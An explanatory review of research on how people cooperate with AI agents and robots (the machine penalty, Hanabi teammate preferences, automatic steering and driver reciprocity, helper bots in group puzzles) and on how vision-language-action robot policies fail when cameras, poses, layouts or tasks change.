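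The comment also shows that people can feel guilty towards a machine. McKee and colleagues had no human partners for comparison, so their studies can't show whether people would have felt worse about taking coins from a person.

Warmth may also affect what people expect. Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, varied the warmth and competence of human and AI partners in a trust game with a representative sample of 400 US residents. People trusted AI partners less than human ones, especially when warmth was low. This conflicts with the 2021 result that Americans were as willing to trust an AI as a person. Participants in the 2021 study had read that the AI was being developed to reason like humans, which may have reassured them.

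### Equal scores, unequal liking

In the card game Hanabi, people can come to dislike a partner that helps them score well. They cannot blame a bad experience on a selfish partner, as players in Coins can, because partners in Hanabi share a single score. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two agents. One was an other-play agent, trained to avoid arbitrary conventions as described earlier, and the other was SmartBot, which follows rules that a programmer wrote. The players did not know which agent was which, and half of them met the other-play agent first.

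Team scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.71), but in the final comparison people said they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable. They also considered it the better Hanabi player. Only mental workload showed no clear difference. Players' comments suggest this was partly because some had given up on working with the other-play agent and so found it undemanding. One player said "At this point, I don't know what the point is" after the agent ignored several hints.

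Some people disliked the agent they had scored best with. Three players scored 24 out of 25 with the other-play agent, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and only 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 players who considered themselves experienced rated the other-play agent much lower than the novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, a follow-up study, notes that SmartBot uses common human conventions. Experienced players know what a hint normally means, so they notice when a partner ignores that meaning. Siu and colleagues report that experience correlated with higher scores only in the SmartBot games, but the two correlations (0.25 and 0.19) are too close to be strong evidence of a difference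 between the agents.

The study tested only one agent of each kind, so it can't show that people generally prefer rule-based agents to learned ones. The follow-up, *In Pursuit Of Predictive Models Of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), tested a wider range of agents with 241 people. A team's score again predicted people's preferences poorly. Three measures taken from games between AI agents predicted them better: how varied an agent's actions were, how dominant its strategy was, and how well it teamed with other AI agents. Developers may therefore be able to use tests between agents to help predict whether people will like an agent.

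In the *Overcooked* study by Jha and colleagues, people also scored highest with a different agent from the one they rated best. A developer who chooses an agent by score alone could pick the wrong one for users who are free to stop using it, and expert users are the most likely to stop.

### What reduces the penalty

Sanctions help people cooperate with each other, and they may also help people cooperate with machines. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (2025), Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues placed nearly 2,000 people in groups of four for 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, players decided how many tokens to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player who contributed one token got back 0.4, while the group gained 0.6.

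All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. Because the partners were human in every group, any difference between the groups had to start with what players believed about their partners. Depending on the condition, players could also see what each partner had contributed, and could pay to reward or punish individual partners.

| What players could do | Machine penalty, in tokens per round (95% confidence interval) |
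|---|---|
| Contribute only | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each partner's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See, and reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but the gap disappeared only when players could use both. Based on an unplanned analysis, the researchers suggest that people who believed their partners were machines tested how little they could give and still earn rewards. The possibility of punishment seems to have stopped this, although players rarely punished anyone.

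Having both tools rather than only one raised contributions by 1.8 tokens among people who believed their partners were machines, and lowered them by 1.0 among people who knew their partners were human. The second change was not statistically significant, but it may have helped to close the gap between the two groups. A designer who wants as much cooperation as possible, rather than just equal treatment, therefore has less reason to combine the tools. People also seem unlikely to accept a household robot that fines them.

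The penalty did not appear in groups where players believed only one or two of their partners were machines. Most of these studies pair one person with one machine, so they may overstate the problem for a robot that joins a human crew.

Makovi and colleagues review attempts to make robots look human by giving them eyes, emotional displays, gendered features or humanoid bodies, and conclude that this strategy has not been very effective.

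Conversation looks more promising. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. Some could not communicate with it, some chatted with it only before the first round, and some did so before every round. Communication was the main influence on whether people cooperated with the AI, and a single exchange was enough. In an earlier experiment with 1,152 people, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) found that agents built on language models can remove the penalty in games with communication. The S++ program that lost ten points through disclosure could not talk, so its result may not apply to a robot that can explain what it is about to do.

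### From games to shared physical work

In an economic game, a person exploits a machine by choosing an option on a screen, and the gain is certain and immediate. Physical tasks offer different temptations. Two partners carrying a table are like players in a stag hunt, since both want the table to arrive and neither gains by letting go. The machine penalty was small or absent in the stag hunt. But the person could still let the robot take more of the weight, and both may want to go through the door at the same moment. Karpus and colleagues describe a traffic version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cars meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road, and each driver can slow down or push through.

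Stepping in front of a robot is also riskier than keeping 100 points in the trust game, because the person has to trust the robot to notice and stop. High expectations of machines did no harm to players in that game, but they could lead to injuries if people overestimate what a robot can sense. People may also learn to keep their distance after a robot makes a mistake, and their caution would look like courtesy.

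Results from studies with physical robots partly match those of the screen experiments. Karpus and colleagues cite Torta and colleagues (2013) and Sandoval and colleagues (2016), who found that people cooperated less with machines than with humans. They also cite Whiting and colleagues (2021), whose robot talked and did not hide that it was a robot. People and this robot cooperated more efficiently than people did with each other, yet people still cooperated less with the robot than with other humans. As in the screen experiments, the task was an economic game.

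Evidence from movement is thinner and more mixed. Some people in Carroll and colleagues' kitchens deliberately obstructed the agent, but in the hallway study by Goyal and colleagues, people did most of the avoiding, even though the robot would also move aside. That doesn't look like exploitation, but the walkers may not have known the robot would give way, and the study had no human in the robot's place for comparison. A direct test would have people carry the same load or share the same corridor with a remotely operated robot that moves identically each time, and vary only whether they believe a person or a program controls it. Researchers could then measure who carries the weight and who steps aside.

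## How machines change coordination between people

The machine penalty concerns a person facing a machine, but machines can also change how people treat each other. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, they often follow an unspoken rule, such as taking turns to give way. If their cars can brake or steer by themselves, removing the danger of a collision, the drivers may have less reason to follow the rule.

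Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, studied driving coordination with 300 people in 150 pairs. Each person drove a palm-sized robot car from home over the internet and saw the track through a camera on the car. Each pair played ten rounds, with the two cars starting at opposite ends of a single road. Each driver's bonus began at $1.50 and shrank until the car reached the far end. Drivers who collided or took more than 30 seconds earned nothing for that round. A driver could avoid the other car by leaving the road, but this cut the car's speed by 75%.

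### How automatic steering changes the payoffs

Game theorists call this the chicken game. Let b be the bonus for driving the whole road without obstruction, and c the cost of swerving off it by hand. If both drivers go straight, automatic steering prevents a crash by swerving their cars at the last moment, at a cost of c*. The amounts below are illustrative, with b = $1.50, c = $0.50 and c* = $0.40.

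| Your choice | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, manual car | 0 | b = $1.50 |
| Go straight, automatic steering | b − c* = $1.10 | b = $1.50 |
| Swerve by hand, either car | b − c = $1.00 | b − c = $1.00 |

In a manual car, the best choice depends on the other driver. Two drivers who take turns giving way earn $1.50 and $1.00 in alternate rounds, an average of $1.25 each. If each instead swerves at random two times in three, the rate at which neither can gain by changing alone, they crash in one round out of nine and average $1.00 each.

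With automatic steering, going straight pays more whatever the other driver does. If both drivers go straight, each earns $1.10, although they would still average $1.25 each by taking turns.

Automatic steering also changes the cost of giving way first. A manual driver who sees the other car coming straight on loses nothing by swerving, since the alternative is a crash. With automatic steering, giving way costs the driver 10 cents, because they earn $1.00 instead of $1.10. They come out ahead only if the other driver gives way in the next round, which is worth 40 cents. Two drivers who trusted each other could still take turns, but one of them would have to risk the 10 cents first.

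Shirado and colleagues compare the changed game to a prisoner's dilemma, but the match is loose. Mutual cooperation leaves drivers worse off here, because two who both swerve by hand earn less than two who both go straight. Drivers gain only by alternating.

### What the drivers did

The main experiment involved 240 of the participants. Manual cars only warned the driver of an obstacle. Cars with automatic braking also stopped once, at a fixed distance, and then let the driver decide what to do next. Cars with automatic steering swerved if the driver kept going after the warning. A fourth group of cars had both systems. The two drivers in a pair always had the same equipment and knew it. In half of the pairs, the drivers could also send each other two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

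| Driving system | One driver gave way (no messaging) | Took turns (no messaging) | Took turns (with messaging) | Drivers who sent a message, when able to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% | 42.3% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Braking and steering | Similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% | 17.7% |

The first three columns give shares of rounds. In most of the remaining rounds, both cars swerved.

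Turn-taking starts in two steps. One driver gives way early enough for the other to notice and carry on, and in a later round the other driver gives way in return. Automatic braking helped with the first step because the stop gave each driver time to see what the other was doing, and messages helped with the second.

Automatic steering interfered with both steps. Drivers approached faster, and in 97% of cases without messaging they had not swerved by the time the warning sounded. Even when one driver swerved first, it was usually too late for the other to benefit. The faster approach also hampered messaging, and drivers sent a message that the other received in time on only 5.3% of occasions.

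Manual drivers without messaging crashed in 10.7% of rounds. Automatic braking did not significantly change this rate, but automatic steering significantly reduced it. A few crashes still happened because a driver returning to the road could hit the side of the other car.

Drivers with automatic steering also earned more than manual drivers, even the pairs who had managed to take turns, so the loss of turn-taking did not leave them poorer on this road. They finished 2.5 seconds sooner than manual drivers on average, which was worth 12.5 cents a round, because they no longer feared a head-on collision and could accelerate all the way. The worked example predicts the opposite, $1.10 against $1.25, because it ignores speed.

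Any drawback it had was social. People were more satisfied with the other driver when that driver had given way to them, regardless of their own earnings. Higher earnings made them more satisfied with their own driving but not with the other person's.

Shirado and colleagues also scored how much each driver's path helped or hindered the other car. By this measure, 79.3% of drives with automatic steering were purely self-interested, compared with 13.6% of manual drives. Part of this difference comes from the scoring method, which doesn't credit drivers for helping the other car when the automatic steering did the swerving.

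Each condition had only 15 pairs, so the smaller percentages are unreliable. A turn-taking rate of 5.3% means eight rounds out of 150, which a single pair could have produced. The 30 pairs with automatic steering alone never took turns, which is harder to attribute to chance.

### Switching the steering on and off

For another 30 pairs, all of whom could send messages, the researchers switched the automatic steering on or off after the fifth round and told both drivers. Pairs who gained the steering quickly began to give way less often, drive faster, swerve later and send fewer messages.

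Pairs who lost the automatic steering showed no comparable recovery. They gave way about as often as the researchers estimated they would have with the steering still on (p = 0.826), and their driving and messaging did not change significantly either. This makes sense if turn-taking depends on trust, since either driver can end it alone but both are needed to start it. Five rounds of swerving at the same moment may also have established a convention that a driver would have had to break to give way early.

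The researchers studied only 15 such pairs and followed them for five rounds without assistance. They could have missed a modest recovery, and they could not tell how long the habit would have lasted.

### Physical and virtual cars

Developers test many driving systems in simulation, where drivers know that nothing real can crash. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, examined whether that matters. They had 240 people in 120 pairs play the same game with either the robot cars or virtual copies in a simple computer-generated landscape. Everyone knew which kind they were driving. These are the results for pairs without automatic steering:

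| | Crashes, physical cars | Crashes, virtual cars | Took turns, physical cars | Took turns, virtual cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messaging | 11.3% | 18.7% | 4.7% | 15.3% |
| With messaging | 10.7% | 22.7% | 24.7% | 17.3% |

Messaging raised turn-taking by 20 percentage points with physical cars but by only 2 with virtual ones, so tests run only in simulation would have missed most of the benefit. The researchers think that people treat a partner as more authentic when they believe the encounter is real. But the physical cars also had friction and less precise control, which may explain part of the difference.

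No pair of drivers with automatic steering took turns, whether their cars were physical or virtual and whether or not they could send messages. One driver wrote that they let the steering handle obstacles and "wasn't really concerned about the other driver". A driver of a physical car without automatic steering wrote, "We took turns staying on the road."

The physical-car results are almost identical to those from 2023, including the same 24.7% for turn-taking with messaging. Shirado and colleagues do not state whether the two papers share sessions. If the papers do, only the virtual cars provide new evidence that automatic steering suppresses turn-taking.

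### Deciding in advance

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) reports that people cooperate more when they programme their vehicles to act for them than when they drive themselves, so people don't always become more selfish when a machine acts for them.

Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played online in groups of four. Each time their simulated car stopped, they could turn on the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off to save energy for everyone's benefit. Half decided at each of ten stops, and the other half programmed the car's choice beforehand. Those who programmed the car left the air conditioning off more often, however selfish or selfless they considered themselves.

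Four more experiments brought the total to 1,225 people. According to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, the increase in cooperation persisted when people could reprogramme the car during the game, and it also appeared in an abstract dilemma without vehicles. People adjusted their programmes to how the others behaved. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also found that people cooperated more when they programmed a vehicle in advance.

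In the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), co-author Jonathan Gratch says the researchers had expected people to show less concern for others when acting through a machine. The paper explains the opposite result by arguing that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent. Someone choosing a car's temperature setting beforehand doesn't feel the heat that a driver would, and can weigh comfort against the effect on everyone. But in *Social Function of Emotions* (2019), a report on the wider research programme, Gratch says the mechanism behind this kind of result is unclear.

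People may also cooperate more when artificial agents play the whole game for them. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, participants faced a shared risk that their group could reduce through contributions. Groups succeeded more often when participants delegated to agents, but the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants also underestimated how much the agents would contribute.

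None of these games required players to use split-second timing or read another driver's movements. They show that people can choose a considerate rule for a machine, but not that two such rules would work together on a narrow road. In the worked example, two cars that always give way would earn their owners only $1.00 a round, less than two selfish drivers with automatic steering would earn.

### Random moves in a group puzzle

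In the experiments described so far, each machine acted for one person. Machines can also join a group as extra members and change how the people in it deal with one another. Shirado and Christakis (2017) studied this in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, with 4,000 people in 230 online sessions. The task was a puzzle on a screen, so the machines were software bots without bodies.

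Each session had a network of 20 positions, and each player chose one of three colours. The group had five minutes to arrange the colours so that no two linked players had the same one, and everyone earned more if the group finished sooner. Players could see only the colours of their direct neighbours. Unlike the drivers, they had no conflict of interest.

Such a group can still get stuck even when each player chooses sensibly. Suppose two linked players are both green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. Either player will clash with one neighbour whatever colour they choose. Solving the problem may require someone to accept more clashes for a while so that others can change colour, but a player who sees only their own neighbours has no obvious reason to do so.

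In some sessions, three bots replaced three people. They usually chose the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours, but some picked at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots' positions were well connected, poorly connected or random.

Groups solved the puzzle in 67% of the 30 sessions without bots, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. With bots that acted randomly 10% of the time and occupied well-connected positions, they solved it in 85% of 20 sessions, and the median time fell to 103.1 seconds. Adding these bots worked about as well as fixing three positions in advance at colours known to fit a complete solution, although the bots had information only about their neighbours' colours.

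The bots also changed how people played. Bots with no randomness made the people around them more rigid, and those people got stuck more often. Bots that were random 30% of the time made the whole network unstable. With bots that were random 10% of the time, well-connected people experimented more, those at the edges became steadier, and clashes cleared up even between people with no direct link to a bot. But the more random the bots were, the less satisfied people were with their fellow players.

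Only one of the nine combinations of randomness and position significantly beat the all-human groups (p = 0.015). If the bots had no effect and the nine comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be about 13%. Luck is a less likely explanation because a test across all the conditions also found a difference (p = 0.024), and the benefit appeared again in a separate experiment with 340 people who knew they were playing with bots.

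A similar approach can work when people's interests do conflict. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, found that bots could increase cooperation by intervening in who was connected to whom. One bot was enough, and the approach worked when people knew it was a bot.

### Replacing a decision or supporting it

Shirado and colleagues attribute the difference between automatic braking and automatic steering to how much each leaves the driver to decide. Automatic braking supports the decision about who gives way, because it stops the car and leaves the choice to the driver, while automatic steering replaces that decision. In their account, drivers with automatic steering stop seeing the narrow road as a problem they share with another person, and so lose the habit of returning favours.

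Braking and steering also differ in other ways, most obviously in their payoffs. The researchers included cars with both systems partly to address this. These cars stopped first and then moved off the road at a quarter of their speed, so swerving automatically cost more than swerving by hand. If c* is now $0.70, two drivers who both go straight earn $0.80 each, so swerving, which earns $1.00, is again the better choice against a driver who won't yield. If only payoffs mattered, turn-taking should have returned, but with messaging it occurred in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% for manual cars and 32.0% for braking alone.

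This supports the researchers' explanation, but the payoffs could also explain the result. In the illustrative manual game, a driver who refuses to yield when the other driver also refuses ends up $1.00 worse off than if they had swerved. With both systems, the same mistake costs only 20 cents. People may not bother to organise turns when failing to do so costs so little.

The number of messages does not fully explain how often drivers took turns. Drivers with automatic braking sent fewer messages than manual drivers but took turns at least as often. Time may matter more, since the braking system gave drivers a pause to respond to each other, while the steering system encouraged them to rush. A system that moved the car aside early would replace the driver's decision just as fully, but it would leave the road clear for the other car. If two such systems alternated in giving way, the cars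 would take turns perfectly without any goodwill between the drivers.

The programming experiments also suggest that replacing people's decisions is not always harmful. People who used a programmed car cooperated more, even though the car made the choice at the moment of action. They had still decided how the car should treat others. The drivers with automatic steering had no say in its rule, which engineers had designed only to prevent a collision. The bots in the colour puzzle made no decisions for anyone, and their occasional odd moves gave people new options.

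Assistance seems most likely to weaken reciprocity when it protects people from the consequences of ignoring each other and gives them no say in how the machine treats the other person. This narrower explanation fits these results better, but the evidence for it comes from different games, and the robot-car experiments did not include drivers who set their own steering rule in advance. Including such drivers would show whether choosing the rule is enough to preserve turn-taking, or whether people also need to make the choice face to face.

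Shirado (2025), in *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, proposes designing assistance around the relationship between two people instead of around each user. In one experiment the paper describes, GPT-4 suggested messages to people chatting before a prisoner's dilemma. One version based its suggestions on the user's survey answers, and another on whether the two people belonged to the same group. A car could apply the same idea by notifying its driver that the oncoming driver gave way last time.

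## How robot policies fail when conditions change

A robot can fail even when its partner behaves as expected, for example because someone has moved the mugs to another shelf or knocked the camera a few degrees to one side. Researchers have tested such environment shifts most thoroughly on vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The best VLAs complete more than 95% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, but some changes to those tasks reduce their success rate to almost zero. Other changes reduce it much less than they did a year ago.

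### How a VLA learns and acts

Most VLAs learn by imitation. A person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, the instruction, the robot's joint positions and the person's commands. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded moment is close to the command the person gave.

Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) describe a recent example, NEO-VLA, in *From Pixels to Actions*. They took a network already trained on images and text, then trained it on about 2.2 million recordings of real and simulated robots. Developers usually finish with fine-tuning, further training on a small set of demonstrations of the robot's own task. For tests on a real robot, Fan and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task.

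NEO-VLA plans movements by gradually turning random noise into a movement. Each training example mixes a recorded movement a with noise n to give τa + (1 − τ)n, where τ is between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict a − n, the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, the network starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the directions it predicts to reach a movement that suits the current images.

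The robot works in a closed loop, in which it takes pictures, computes a short plan, carries it out and takes new pictures. Each NEO-VLA plan covers 30 steps and takes about 0.29 seconds to compute on a real robot. At 20 steps a second, for example, a plan would last 1.5 seconds, and a robot that carried it out in full could not respond to anything that happened during that time.

### Why small mistakes grow

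In a closed loop, each movement affects what the robot sees next. Suppose the gripper reaches a centimetre too far to the left of a mug. The demonstrators rarely made that mistake, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from it. The next movement is therefore more likely to be wrong too, and may take the gripper even further from anything in the recordings.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had derived in earlier work that year. Suppose a policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator visited, and each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the policy's expected cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most

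T²ε

The limit grows with the square of T, the number of steps in the task, because the first mistake can happen at any step and can spoil the steps that follow. For a task of 300 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the limit is 300² × 0.001 = 90.

That is a worst case, but a robot that never recovers from its first mistake comes within about a factor of two of it. Such a robot has a 74% chance of completing all 300 steps without a mistake (0.999^300). In the other 26% of attempts, every step after the first mistake is also wrong, so the average across all attempts is about 41 wrong steps.

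Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains the policy on the situations that its own mistakes lead to. The developer first trains a policy on demonstrations and lets it run. An expert then states what they would have done in each situation the policy reached. The developer adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. If the final policy has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most

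uTε

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If u is at most 1, the limit for the same 300 steps is 1 × 300 × 0.001 = 0.3, compared with 90 for plain imitation.

The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because it assumes the same error rate in a wider and messier range of situations. It also assumes that mistakes are reversible. If the first wrong movement smashes the mug, u can be as large as 300, and the limit is 90 again. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on computer games, including a racing game, where crashes do no harm. On a physical robot, somebody has to keep supplying corrections while the robot makes real mistakes.

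Environment shift makes compounding errors worse because it can raise the error rate from the first step. A moved camera makes every image unfamiliar, even before the robot has made a mistake. If this raises the error rate from 0.001 to 0.01 per step, the chance of completing 300 steps without a mistake falls from 74% to 5%. A modest loss of accuracy at each step can therefore show up as a very large drop in the success rate.

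### Seven changes to familiar tasks

LIBERO, one of the most widely used benchmarks for VLAs, has 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as picking up a can of alphabet soup. Researchers usually test VLAs on a standard set of 40. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs on versions of these tasks with one kind of condition changed at a time. The table shows success rates for two of those VLAs, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, and for NEO-VLA, which Fan and colleagues tested in 2026.

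| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | NEO-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| Position, angle or field of view of the external camera | 16% | 60% | 95% |
| Starting pose of the robot arm | 7% | 37% | 73% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61% | 82% | 92% |
| Lighting | 80% | 86% | 96% |
| Textures of the table and background | 79% | 92% | 97% |
| Noise or blur in the images | 79% | 77% | 97% |
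| Layout (extra objects, or the target moved) | 70% | 77% | 82% |

Fan and colleagues caution that simulator versions, camera setups and training data differ between papers, so small differences between the columns mean little.

Changes to camera position and starting pose reduced the 2025 models' success rates the most. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped. After the external camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 17% for a version without the wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its view of a nearby object stays much the same wherever the external camera is.

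The fairly high scores for reworded instructions can be explained by policies ignoring their instructions, since rewording then makes little difference. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate barely changed on one group of tasks and fell significantly only on the longest tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero because the robot usually still picked up the original object.

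The layout score also combines two very different results. Adding objects to the table made little difference to several models, but moving the target object sharply lowered their success. Those models had apparently learned the target's usual position better than they had learned to find it.

*LIBERO-PRO* is a benchmark that separates these cases more clearly. It changes the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself, and, as *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) explains, it gives each kind of change its own score. Fan and colleagues report results for five models:

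| What changed | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of objects | 79% | 96% |
| Wording of the instruction | 91% | 98% |
| Position of objects | 0% | 21% |
| Task | 0% | 7% |

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% on the original benchmark largely reflect rote memorisation. The results for moved objects and changed tasks support this. The results for changed appearance suggest that the models also learn something more general about what objects look like, but not enough about how to adjust their movements.

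### New tasks and combined changes

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, tested 12 VLAs, without further training, on 270 simulated scenarios that none had trained on. The scenarios cover six abilities: recognising objects, understanding instructions, using everyday knowledge, reasoning about positions, choosing actions, and combining several skills. Familiar variants stay within the range of layouts, objects and instructions in LIBERO's training data, while unfamiliar variants introduce new kinds of objects, layouts, instructions or combinations of tasks.

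| Model | Familiar variants | Unfamiliar variants |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 64.1% | 45.5% |
| DeepThinkVLA | 47.2% | 14.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 37.3% | 3.2% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 25.6% | 0.0% |
| SimpleVLA-RL | 12.3% | 0.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 32.9% | 7.2% |

SimpleVLA-RL's developers had reported 99.1% on LIBERO, but it scored only 8.0% across all the VLA-GAUGE scenarios. Most of the drop, for this model and the others, came from scenarios within the range of the training data. The time limit may explain part of the drop. It was only 1.1 times the average number of steps people needed, so a slow policy that would eventually have succeeded counted as a failure.

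Larger models did not do consistently better. π0.5, which has 3 billion parameters, beat all five models with 7 to 9 billion. Xiao and colleagues suggest that its varied training data and the way it generates actions may explain this.

In familiar variants, the models were worst at reasoning about positions, with an average success rate of 16.0%. In unfamiliar variants, they were worst at combining skills, with an average of 2.8%, and nine of the 12 models never succeeded. Errors have the most time to compound in tasks that combine skills, since a robot told to open a drawer and put a cup inside has to open the drawer before it can put the cup in.

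Real rooms often change in several ways at once. Opening the curtains, for example, changes the lighting and casts new shadows across the table. Xiao and colleagues therefore tested combinations of changes, drawn from three categories: what the robot sees, how the scene is arranged, and how the robot moves. They scored each model by how much of its normal performance it kept, with 100 meaning no loss.

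| Categories combined | Changes included | Average score | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Starting pose, random errors in movement | 16.5 | 52.4 |
| Two | Size of the target object, random errors in movement, shifted image, vertical change to the camera | 8.5 | 17.7 |
| Three | Eight changes, including background, blocked parts of the image and direction of light | 2.9 | 7.7 |

No model scored highest in all three rows. X-VLA scored 52.4 in the first row but only 3.5 and 0.9 in the other two, so a robot that handles one kind of disturbance well may do badly when other kinds are added.

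These numbers come from a severe stress test, not typical kitchen conditions. Xiao and colleagues looked for combinations of changes that badly hurt the two strongest models, and excluded only those that reduced both to zero. The number of changes also rises from two to four to eight, so the table can't show whether mixing categories is itself harmful or more changes simply do more damage. When they changed one thing at a time, the effect depended heavily on which thing they changed. The two models kept at least 92% of their average performance under every change in diffuse lighting, but only 14% with the worst starting pose.

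### Where long tasks go wrong

In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined where robots fail in simulated kitchen tasks, such as washing lettuce and stacking bowls in a cabinet. They divided each task into two or three stages and recorded the first stage that the robot did not complete. This distinguishes a fumbled first grasp from a failure just before the end, which a success rate can't do. They paired each attempt under changed conditions with one under normal conditions, using the same starting scene and the same random choices by the policy.

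The study required tasks that its VLA, GR00T N1.5, completed at least 60% of the time under normal conditions, and only four of 16 qualified. Two other VLAs succeeded in just one and two of 40 attempts. Current VLAs can struggle with long tasks even when nothing has changed.

On the four tasks that qualified, GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 73.8% of normal attempts. Mild blur and turning the external camera by up to 6 degrees each lowered this by 18.8 percentage points, but blur more often made the robot fail early. Among attempts that succeeded normally but failed under the change, the robot failed before completing the first stage in 36% of those with mild blur and 19% of those with the turned camera. This proportion rose to 59% with stronger blur and 100% with the strongest.

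Under the strongest blur, the robot never completed the first stage, so these failures don't look like a slow build-up of small errors. With the camera turned, the failures were more spread out across the stages, as gradual drift would produce. This evidence is indirect because the first unfinished stage isn't necessarily where the trouble began. A poor grip on a bowl in the first stage, for example, may not cause a drop until the second.

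Turning the camera by up to 2 degrees left the average success rate unchanged, but eight of the 80 matched attempts ended differently. Four went from success to failure and four from failure to success. After such a small change, a robot could start failing at a particular job that someone relies on it to do, and a developer who looks only at the average would see no difference.

Larger changes did not always do more harm. Turning the camera by up to 10 degrees lowered performance by 13.8 points, less than turning it by up to 6 degrees. Changing the brightness barely affected average performance at any level, while moving and turning the robot's base did more damage at each level. Wang and colleagues tested only one policy, so other VLAs may have different weak points.

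### What better training can fix

Some of these weaknesses can shrink quickly. NEO-VLA succeeded in 94.5% of attempts with a moved camera, compared with 15.8% for π0 in the 2025 tests. Many VLAs use a separate network that first condenses images for the rest of the model. NEO-VLA has no such network, and the part that plans movements can use earlier stages of the visual processing, where details of edges and positions may be easier to find. Fan and colleagues found that this access improved success on ordinary LIBERO tasks, so it is a plausible reason for the gains under camera changes, though they did not test that link directly.

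NEO-VLA's 91.7% with reworded instructions is harder to interpret. On LIBERO-PRO, it scored 98.0% when only the wording changed but 6.3% when the task changed. Hiding the instruction from parts of the network changed its movements, so it does use the words, but clearly much less than a person would.

*ΔWAM* (2026) reports a 96.2% success rate with altered starting poses, compared with 72.6% for NEO-VLA and 6.6% for π0. However, its training method alone was not enough to handle changes in viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects.

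Two models with similar scores under normal conditions can differ greatly in robustness. On RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, NEO-VLA's score fell from 75.8% to 69.4% when the environment varied at random, while FastWAM's fell from 77.8% to 1.9%. Part of NEO-VLA's advantage came from continuing to train it on questions about images and text alongside robot movements. When Fan and colleagues left the questions out of the final training, its score in the varied environments was 10.7%. Training on movements alone had apparently damaged some of the general visual knowledge the network started with.

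Developers can also train on disturbed images and instructions. Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, point out that this can conflict with training on clean data, because a policy learns to use fine detail from clean images but to disregard detail that might be wrong from noisy ones. They separate the two by training first on increasingly severe disturbances and then on clean data. Training on one set of disturbances also helps with others, but usually less. For OpenVLA, success rose by up to 12.6 percentage points under disturbances included in training and by up to 7.8 points under others. For π0, the corresponding gains were 16.5 and 5.6 points.

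Training aimed at known weaknesses brought the largest gains. Xiao and colleagues collected scenarios that all 12 models had failed, set some aside for testing, and created variants of the rest, for example by moving objects 1 to 5 centimetres or combining several skills in one task. Fine-tuning π0.5 on successful demonstrations of the training scenarios raised its score on the unperturbed test scenarios by 72.4 points. The score rose by 83.0 points for reasoning about positions and by 32.4 for combining skills.

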